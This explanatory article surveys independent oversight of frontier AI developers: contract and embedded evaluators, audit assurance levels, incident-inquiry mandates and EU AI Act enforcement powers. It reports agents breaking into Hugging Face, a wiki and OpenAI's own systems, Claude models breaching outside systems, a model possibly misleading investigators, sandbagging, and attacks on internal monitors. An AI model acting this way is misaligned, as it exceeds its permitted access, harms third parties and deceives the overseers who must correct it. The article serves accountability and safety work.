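# Independent oversight bodies for AI developers: mandates, access to information and disputes

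## What oversight bodies for AI developers are and how they arose

An independent oversight body for an AI developer is an organisation or panel outside the company's management that reviews the company's models, conduct or safety claims. The developers concerned are frontier companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify them by the computing power they use or the revenue they earn. Outside review began in 2023 with informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside reviewers work inside the company.

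The case for such bodies starts from the information that only a developer has, including its training records, the results of its own tests and logs of what its models do when its staff use them. The developer also decides how much of this to publish. Some developers publish a great deal. Anthropic issues risk reports, which set out its arguments about the dangers its models pose and how it contains them. Together with the documents describing each model, these run to hundreds of pages. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that the length of the documents does not show how complete they are.

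The developer also earns its money by releasing models. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that observers expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion from a share offering valuing it at $2 trillion, while its leaders warned that the technology might destroy humanity. Even if nobody lies, a company under such financial pressure can read ambiguous evidence in its own favour, and outsiders who see only the published evidence cannot tell whether it has.

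Publishing all of a developer's safety information would be unwise. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An outside reviewer can instead read the confidential material and tell the public what it concluded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), working from a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

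### Four kinds of body

The bodies that do this work differ mainly in who appoints them and what they can make a company do.

Evaluators under contract test models, or assess the risks they pose, by agreement with the developer. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The agreement sets what the evaluator may see and say, and a developer that dislikes the results can decline to renew it. Evaluators can study open questions, such as whether a model would act covertly against its developer, because they do not need an agreed standard to measure against. Evaluators whose staff work on the developer's premises or in its internal systems are called embedded evaluators. They have employee-like access if they can also use internal tools, read documents and question staff much as the developer's own risk assessors do.

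A company-appointed board is a panel of outsiders whose members and remit the company chooses, at least at the start. The best known in technology is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts, but Olson called the board "largely toothless". Among AI developers, such panels mostly give advice. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists two that help guide OpenAI's work on users' mental health, a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

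An accredited auditor checks a company's conduct or claims against a stated standard, after a recognised authority has vouched for the auditor's competence. Financial auditing is an example, with public accounting rules and licensed accountants. In AI, accredited firms certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers management procedures and does not assess the danger posed by a particular model. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard existed for a rigorous audit of how dangerous a model is.

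Some people in the field think it is too early to talk about "auditing" and "verifying" AI developers' safety claims. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in her own name, objected in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that a checker could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Her objection applies less to plain promises about conduct, since an auditor could establish today whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run.

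Government bodies are either regulators or testing institutes. Regulators can use the law to demand documents, give orders and impose fines. Testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have public money and expert staff but may depend on developers to give them access.

These bodies are distinct from a company's own board of directors or safety committee. Directors have more direct power than most outside reviewers, since they can dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. In 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. But directors owe their duties to the company and sit at the top of its chain of command. Internal review can still aid accountability, though Diakopoulos (2026) argued in *Auditing AI Behavior* that its value for this purpose depends on how much power and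 independence the reviewing unit has, and that when a product team checks its own work, "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better name than "audit".

Outside reviewers have the opposite weakness. They are independent of the company but often can't make it act. Diakopoulos stressed that somebody else must understand and use the information an audit produces. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She had in mind tools such as a duty to fix what testers find and a channel for reporting failed checks to people outside the company.

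### What a reviewer can see

Black-box access means that a reviewer can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a paying customer can. Diakopoulos treated this access as the minimum for any audit of a model.

A reviewer with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, or its activations, the values the model computes while processing an input. To test a model's safety guardrails, a black-box tester can try thousands of harmful requests and count the refusals. A reviewer who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little more on chosen examples, to see whether the guardrails still work.

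Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It fits neither category neatly, because developers often hide it from users but a reviewer can read it without touching the weights. It is useful because it shows how a model arrived at an answer. Wrong answers alone may not reveal whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or is failing the test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI let several outside organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought to look for sandbagging.

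A model's reasoning text can also leave out factors that affect its answers. Krywko described experiments by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

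### From the GPT-4 tests to the pledges of 2026

In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, access to GPT-4 before its release. The testers saw several early versions but could not fine-tune them, and they never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the document it published with the model that no one could reliably judge its risky capabilities until the testers had fine-tuned the final version themselves.

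Some people took METR for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published by the end of May 2024, says that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision to release, and METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Later arrangements can fairly be judged on the same points: whether the reviewer may disclose its findings, whether the company has to take them into account, and whether the reviewer has enough access to evaluate properly.

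Governments had meanwhile begun to build their own expertise. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Union instead wrote duties for developers into its AI Act, with an AI Office inside the European Commission to supervise the makers of general-purpose models.

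Testing by contract became routine. METR lists fifteen reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen and were done without company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to and free use of their models.

Some outside experts reviewed a developer's methods rather than testing its models. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through fine-tuning. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

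Apollo Research observed in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time, and a model that works against its developer can do harm during that internal use. Much of the risk also depends on things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alarms.

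A pilot in early 2026 went some way towards examining the company as well. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside the developers. These agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

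In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work on its premises for six days, and METR published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents of its own. In September it emerged that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode. Agents had taken over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Apollo Research argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

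On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which AI models become more capable, with embedded evaluators as the first step. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

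The idea drew objections almost immediately. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing reviewers among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested such a body in July, modelled on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators.

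The two companies have carried out their pledges unevenly. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, each with a defined task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agreed, pointing to narrow scopes and limits on talking to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation yet exist and that it expected to deepen the relationships. That may happen, but assessors in the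 pilot need the company's approval to speak freely with an employee, which is not employee-like access in the ordinary sense.

### The bodies in December 2026

In December 2026, evaluators under contract do most of the outside examination of frontier developers, and a few of them are embedded. Their rights come from voluntary agreements with the developers, who also signed the White House Accord of September 2026 voluntarily. Panels appointed by the companies give advice. No accredited profession yet audits the dangers of frontier models. The British and American institutes have worked mainly by agreement with the companies whose models they test. Prosecutors and courts can compel a developer to produce evidence, but only during an investigation or a lawsuit. The European Commission holds the standing compulsory powers and exercises them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has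 been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a company that refuses.

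## Writing the mandate: what is reviewed, how deeply and to what effect

Most outside reviewers of AI developers have only the rights that an agreement gives them, so what they can find out depends largely on its wording. The mandate is the document that sets what a body may review, for whom, with what access and with what effect. If it is vague, outsiders can easily assume the review was more thorough than it was. METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because people had mistaken its informal tests for audits.

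### One model or the whole company

The narrowest review covers a single model shortly before its release. METR still does this regularly, for example with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The subject is clear, the work takes weeks, and the result can inform a decision the developer is about to make.

But such a mandate leaves out models that the developer never plans to release. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production.

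In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for reviewing the company as a whole. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one component and people take the finding as a verdict on the company. A developer's flagship model may be well controlled while an internal tool with broader permissions is not. The company may also change the filters, tools or instructions around a model after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may cause harm when software chains together many of its actions. A company can also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, so that a thief can run the model without the public safeguards.

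A company-wide review covers computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use can point to training runs that nobody mentioned, and interviews can show who approves a release and whether staff cut corners. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on agents used inside four developers, was an early review of this kind. Reviewing a whole company takes longer and is more intrusive than reviewing a single model, and a reviewer with a huge remit and only a few weeks may examine whatever is easiest to see. A workable compromise is to review the company at intervals and individual models in between, with each report on a model stating what it leaves out.

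The mandate also has to name the risks to be reviewed. Brundage and colleagues propose covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. In their comparison, the frontier AI laws of California and New York omit the last category, and the European Union's code of practice covers it in part. A body whose mandate copied the list of risks from the state laws would have no authority to investigate users' dependence on a chatbot.

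### Depth and the AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much trust an audit's conclusions deserve. The level describes the auditor's confidence and does not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor does | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
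|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system, reads some non-public material and takes most company statements on trust | Abilities that are hard to draw out of the model, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Examines one or more systems and wider company practice, repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
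| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Monitors continuously, with authority to examine any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Adds hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

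A favourable AAL-1 report means little more than that the auditor saw no glaring problem in the time available. Brundage and colleagues admit that this would not count as an audit in some other professions. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and checks that the model under audit is the one the company deploys. These steps can catch negligence or cherry-picked test results, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying.

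AAL-3 should expose most concealment, though *Frontier AI Auditing* says that a very sceptical party would not rely on it where the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for that party and is modelled on the verification of arms control treaties. It could be used, for example, to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 its authors thought that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year with some investment, and that the two higher levels might become feasible in 2027. Their cost estimates carried "very high uncertainty", and the lower figures may be too low for a complicated case. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, supplied free by OpenAI, in six days on the Hugging Face incident, an amount within the paper's range for an entire AAL-1 engagement.

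A drafter can use the levels to stop a report from claiming too much. If the mandate allows three weeks with one model, the conclusion should state both limits. A statement that "the company manages its risks well" would need at least the interviews and records of AAL-2.

### What the reviewer has to answer

Checking compliance with a standard gives the most comparable results, since two auditors with the same rules should reach similar conclusions. It works well for conduct, such as whether a developer followed its own release procedure. But if the standard omits the main danger or has fallen behind the technology, a company can pass while the danger remains. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

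Another option is to review the developer's own argument that its risks are low. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The developer has already gathered the evidence, so the reviewer can concentrate on weak steps in the reasoning. But the developer has also chosen which risks to discuss, so the mandate should let the reviewer raise dangers that the developer left out. Otherwise, even a careful review may miss them.

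In a fresh assessment, the reviewer decides what to test. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which a review of the companies' documents would probably have missed. METR also made its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Fresh assessments are harder to compare with one another, and they depend heavily on the reviewer's skill and choice of tests.

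Cotra considers talk of auditing premature and thinks outside reviewers should mostly be doing this kind of work. She is concerned with loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, and expects that reducing it durably will take technical standards enforced across the industry and between countries. Writing those standards would require agreement on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and whether those measures work. People do not agree on these points. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

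Cotra wants investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists who have no stake in faster development could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell a good evaluator from a lenient one, which is difficult if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

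*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared eight months before Cotra's essay, but it comes closest to an auditors' answer to it. The paper accepts that the kind of auditing it describes does not yet exist. Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI promotes such auditing, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that "we're not starting from scratch, but we have a long way to go". Besides confirming company claims, the paper's auditors would judge a developer against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry, choose their own measures, and state which assumptions they had not tested. On this view, auditing can begin with what can be checked now and improve through pilots.

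Both positions are reasonable if the mandate separates a company's conduct, which an auditor can already check, from the danger its models pose. Even at a higher assurance level, an auditor cannot determine whether the next model will try to escape control, because there is no valid measure of this and more access does not provide one. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

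They do differ from Cotra over evidence. Their system relies on the public trusting experts who have seen confidential material, whereas she wants readers to see enough to reach their own view. She acknowledges that her own practice falls a little short of this, since METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

### A mandate for investigating an incident

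An incident inquiry has to establish why a model acted as it did, because the remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough, but a model that meant to disable the monitoring would find a way around the filter.

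METR published a framework for such inquiries on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should first examine the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then examine the causes, asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

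To answer these questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar episodes. For a deeper inquiry, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

The mandate that METR agreed with OpenAI a day later was much narrower. It had seven questions:

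- which models were involved, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, in order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated;
- whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resemble questions in METR's framework. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, or how training had produced the behaviour. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also outside the review's scope.

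OpenAI gave the investigators generous access in some respects. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

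This mandate was good for finding out what happened in one week of July, but it left out training and remedies, so it was poor for learning whether something similar would happen again. METR had suggested that a narrow first inquiry could establish basic facts quickly, and this one fits that description, but a second inquiry would have to examine the causes. OpenAI did let METR publish the scope and terms, and every mandate should allow at least that, so that readers can see such gaps.

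Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. METR may see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The wider period matters because Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only while gathering transcripts for METR in August.

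Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning contained statements that the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. A mandate based on the July account could have confined investigators to the faulty test set-up. Anthropic then looked for the source of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single root cause. An incident mandate should therefore require investigators to look for the cause but allow them to report that it is unknown.

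### What a finding can make the company do

Developers most readily accept reviews that result only in advice, and such reviews suit methods that are still experimental. But a company can ignore advice without anyone outside knowing. Requiring the company to answer each recommendation in writing helps, and OpenAI did something similar when it published its reasons for rejecting some of the outside advice on gpt-oss.

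A published opinion reaches people who can act on it, such as customers, investors, insurers and regulators. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. That is good for safety, but if the report describes only the repaired system, readers will not learn how the company operated before the audit. The mandate can require the report to describe the original fault too, in general terms if the details are dangerous.

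Making release conditional on a review gives the reviewer leverage, but it also puts the reviewer under the greatest pressure when a delay would cost the company most. It does not cover models that the company is already using internally. To certify that a model is safe, the reviewer would need measures that Cotra says do not exist. Confirming that the developer completed the tests and approvals in its own release policy is a more modest task, which Brundage and colleagues place within AAL-2.

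A binding order can go further and stop a training run or the internal use of a model. To issue one, the reviewer needs either legal authority or the developer's advance promise to comply, like Meta's promise to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. Orders make most sense where the breach is clear and waiting is dangerous. If the evidence is a contested estimate of what a model might do, an order will probably lead to a dispute over how the estimate was made. A drafter can give one body different powers for different findings, for instance by letting it order a developer to restore a promised safeguard but only advise on how to improve alignment research.

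The mandate should also set a consequence for withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in finance already allow. Otherwise a developer may benefit from withholding a damaging document.

### When a review starts and how long it lasts

Different parts of a company change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track whatever changes from day to day, such as the configuration of a deployed model. Each conclusion would apply under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and would lapse or lose force when those changed. Similarly,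 in aviation, an organisation has to seek an amendment to its certificate if it no longer meets the requirements. AI auditors have not yet agreed how large a change has to be to require a new review, so for now each mandate has to define this.

An incident inquiry that only the company can start may start late or never. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. A mandate could also let a report from a victim or an employee trigger an inquiry. Depending on the company for an invitation can also affect an investigator's judgement. METR wrote that, while drafting and editing its report, it was conscious that it might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR stood by its conclusions,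 but an investigator with a guaranteed right to examine the next incident would have less reason to worry about this.

The time allowed for a review affects the quality of the evidence. OpenAI at first planned for two days on its premises, and METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and METR did not receive a set meant to include every agent that had used the agents' main message board until the third visit. Six days was still too short to read so much material by hand, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR thought that people with enough time would have avoided most of those errors.

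METR's framework allows weeks or months for a full inquiry. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, and the company says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. But an extension requires the consent of both sides, so Anthropic could still refuse one.

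## Powers to demand information under European Union law

The European Commission, unlike a reviewer working under contract, can use legal powers when a developer refuses to cooperate. Under the AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes and impose fines. Article 55 adds duties for makers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

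The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time, on 2 August 2026, as Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. These powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, and the European Commission's official texts, which include amendments up to 27 July 2026, show no changes to them.

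The AI Office exercises these powers for the Commission. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Requesting documents and information

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to obtain information for the panel's work if the panel can justify the need.

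The AI Office may talk to the company before sending a request. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in the EU, reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and put additional questions to makers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions included how developers prevent model theft, how much access they give to outside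 evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but in October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office judged them insufficient before it sent its requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A reviewer under contract could only have asked the companies again, without the power to require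 an answer.

Even a binding request produces only the information the Commission thinks to ask for. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a developer's safety claims rest on choices the law does not oblige it to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Article 91 seems broad enough for the AI Office to ask about them now, but the answers would be easier to compare if every developer described its choices in the same terms.

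### Evaluating a model

The AI Office may evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access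 that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging that would record the tests, since those records could show the developer which weaknesses the testers were looking for.

The Commission must set out the access it wants in a formal decision with a deadline. It can also specify the minimum speed and capacity of the connection. A very slow connection could make it impossible to run a large set of tests.

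On paper, this is more access than OpenAI gave METR after the attack on Hugging Face, when METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack. But Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no express right to search a developer's offices or interview its staff. An embedded evaluator whose contract grants broad access may therefore learn things about daily practice that the Commission would have to request in writing.

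The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel or by public procurement. It must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but not every contract automatically disqualifies an expert. The requirement could complicate the appointment of organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which have the relevant experience partly because they work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

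The developer may object in writing to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, or if the expert loses independence or fails to protect confidential information.

### Requiring changes, withdrawal or recall

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures where "necessary and appropriate". These requests are in effect orders, since a company that fails to comply can be fined. The Commission may tell a developer to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU. It may require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

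The Commission can require a developer to reduce risk only after an evaluation, so its ability to test models is important. If the AI Office lacks the staff or expertise to complete one, the Commission cannot use this power, however worrying the developer's documents are. It can still negotiate. If the developer offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

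The European Commission can also act before it opens proceedings for a fine. Its implementing regulation allows interim measures in urgent cases if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law. However, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might well argue in court that they go beyond what Parliament and the member states agreed.

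On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalls when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen thought it was new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with particular incidents, but considered a recall unlikely.

### Fines and the developer's right to reply

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The fine's deterrent effect on a frontier developer depends on what the developer could gain by refusing to provide information.

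The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, withholds access to a model or fails to carry out a required measure. Each is a separate ground, so a developer can be fined for obstruction even if its model turns out to be safe. Article 101 also refers to periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but sets no rate for them.

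Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The company also receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted documents in the Commission's file, except its internal papers, on condition that they do not share them with the company. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

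These safeguards protect developers from hasty or ill-founded penalties, but they also take time. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. Any court challenge extends that limit.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had formally evaluated a model, required a measure or imposed a fine under these articles. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September at the latest, but apparently not under Article 92. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos.

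### Models that have not reached the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a closed test fits neither category well, because its developer did not intend a real-world test but the damage occurred on real systems.

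The scope of the exclusion matters for the attack on Hugging Face because most of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model. The Commission has a stronger claim to information about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. It could also ask whether the same weaknesses in security or monitoring affect models that OpenAI sells in the EU. But if a court read the exclusion broadly, the Commission could have trouble obtaining the research model, which would be the most useful evidence.

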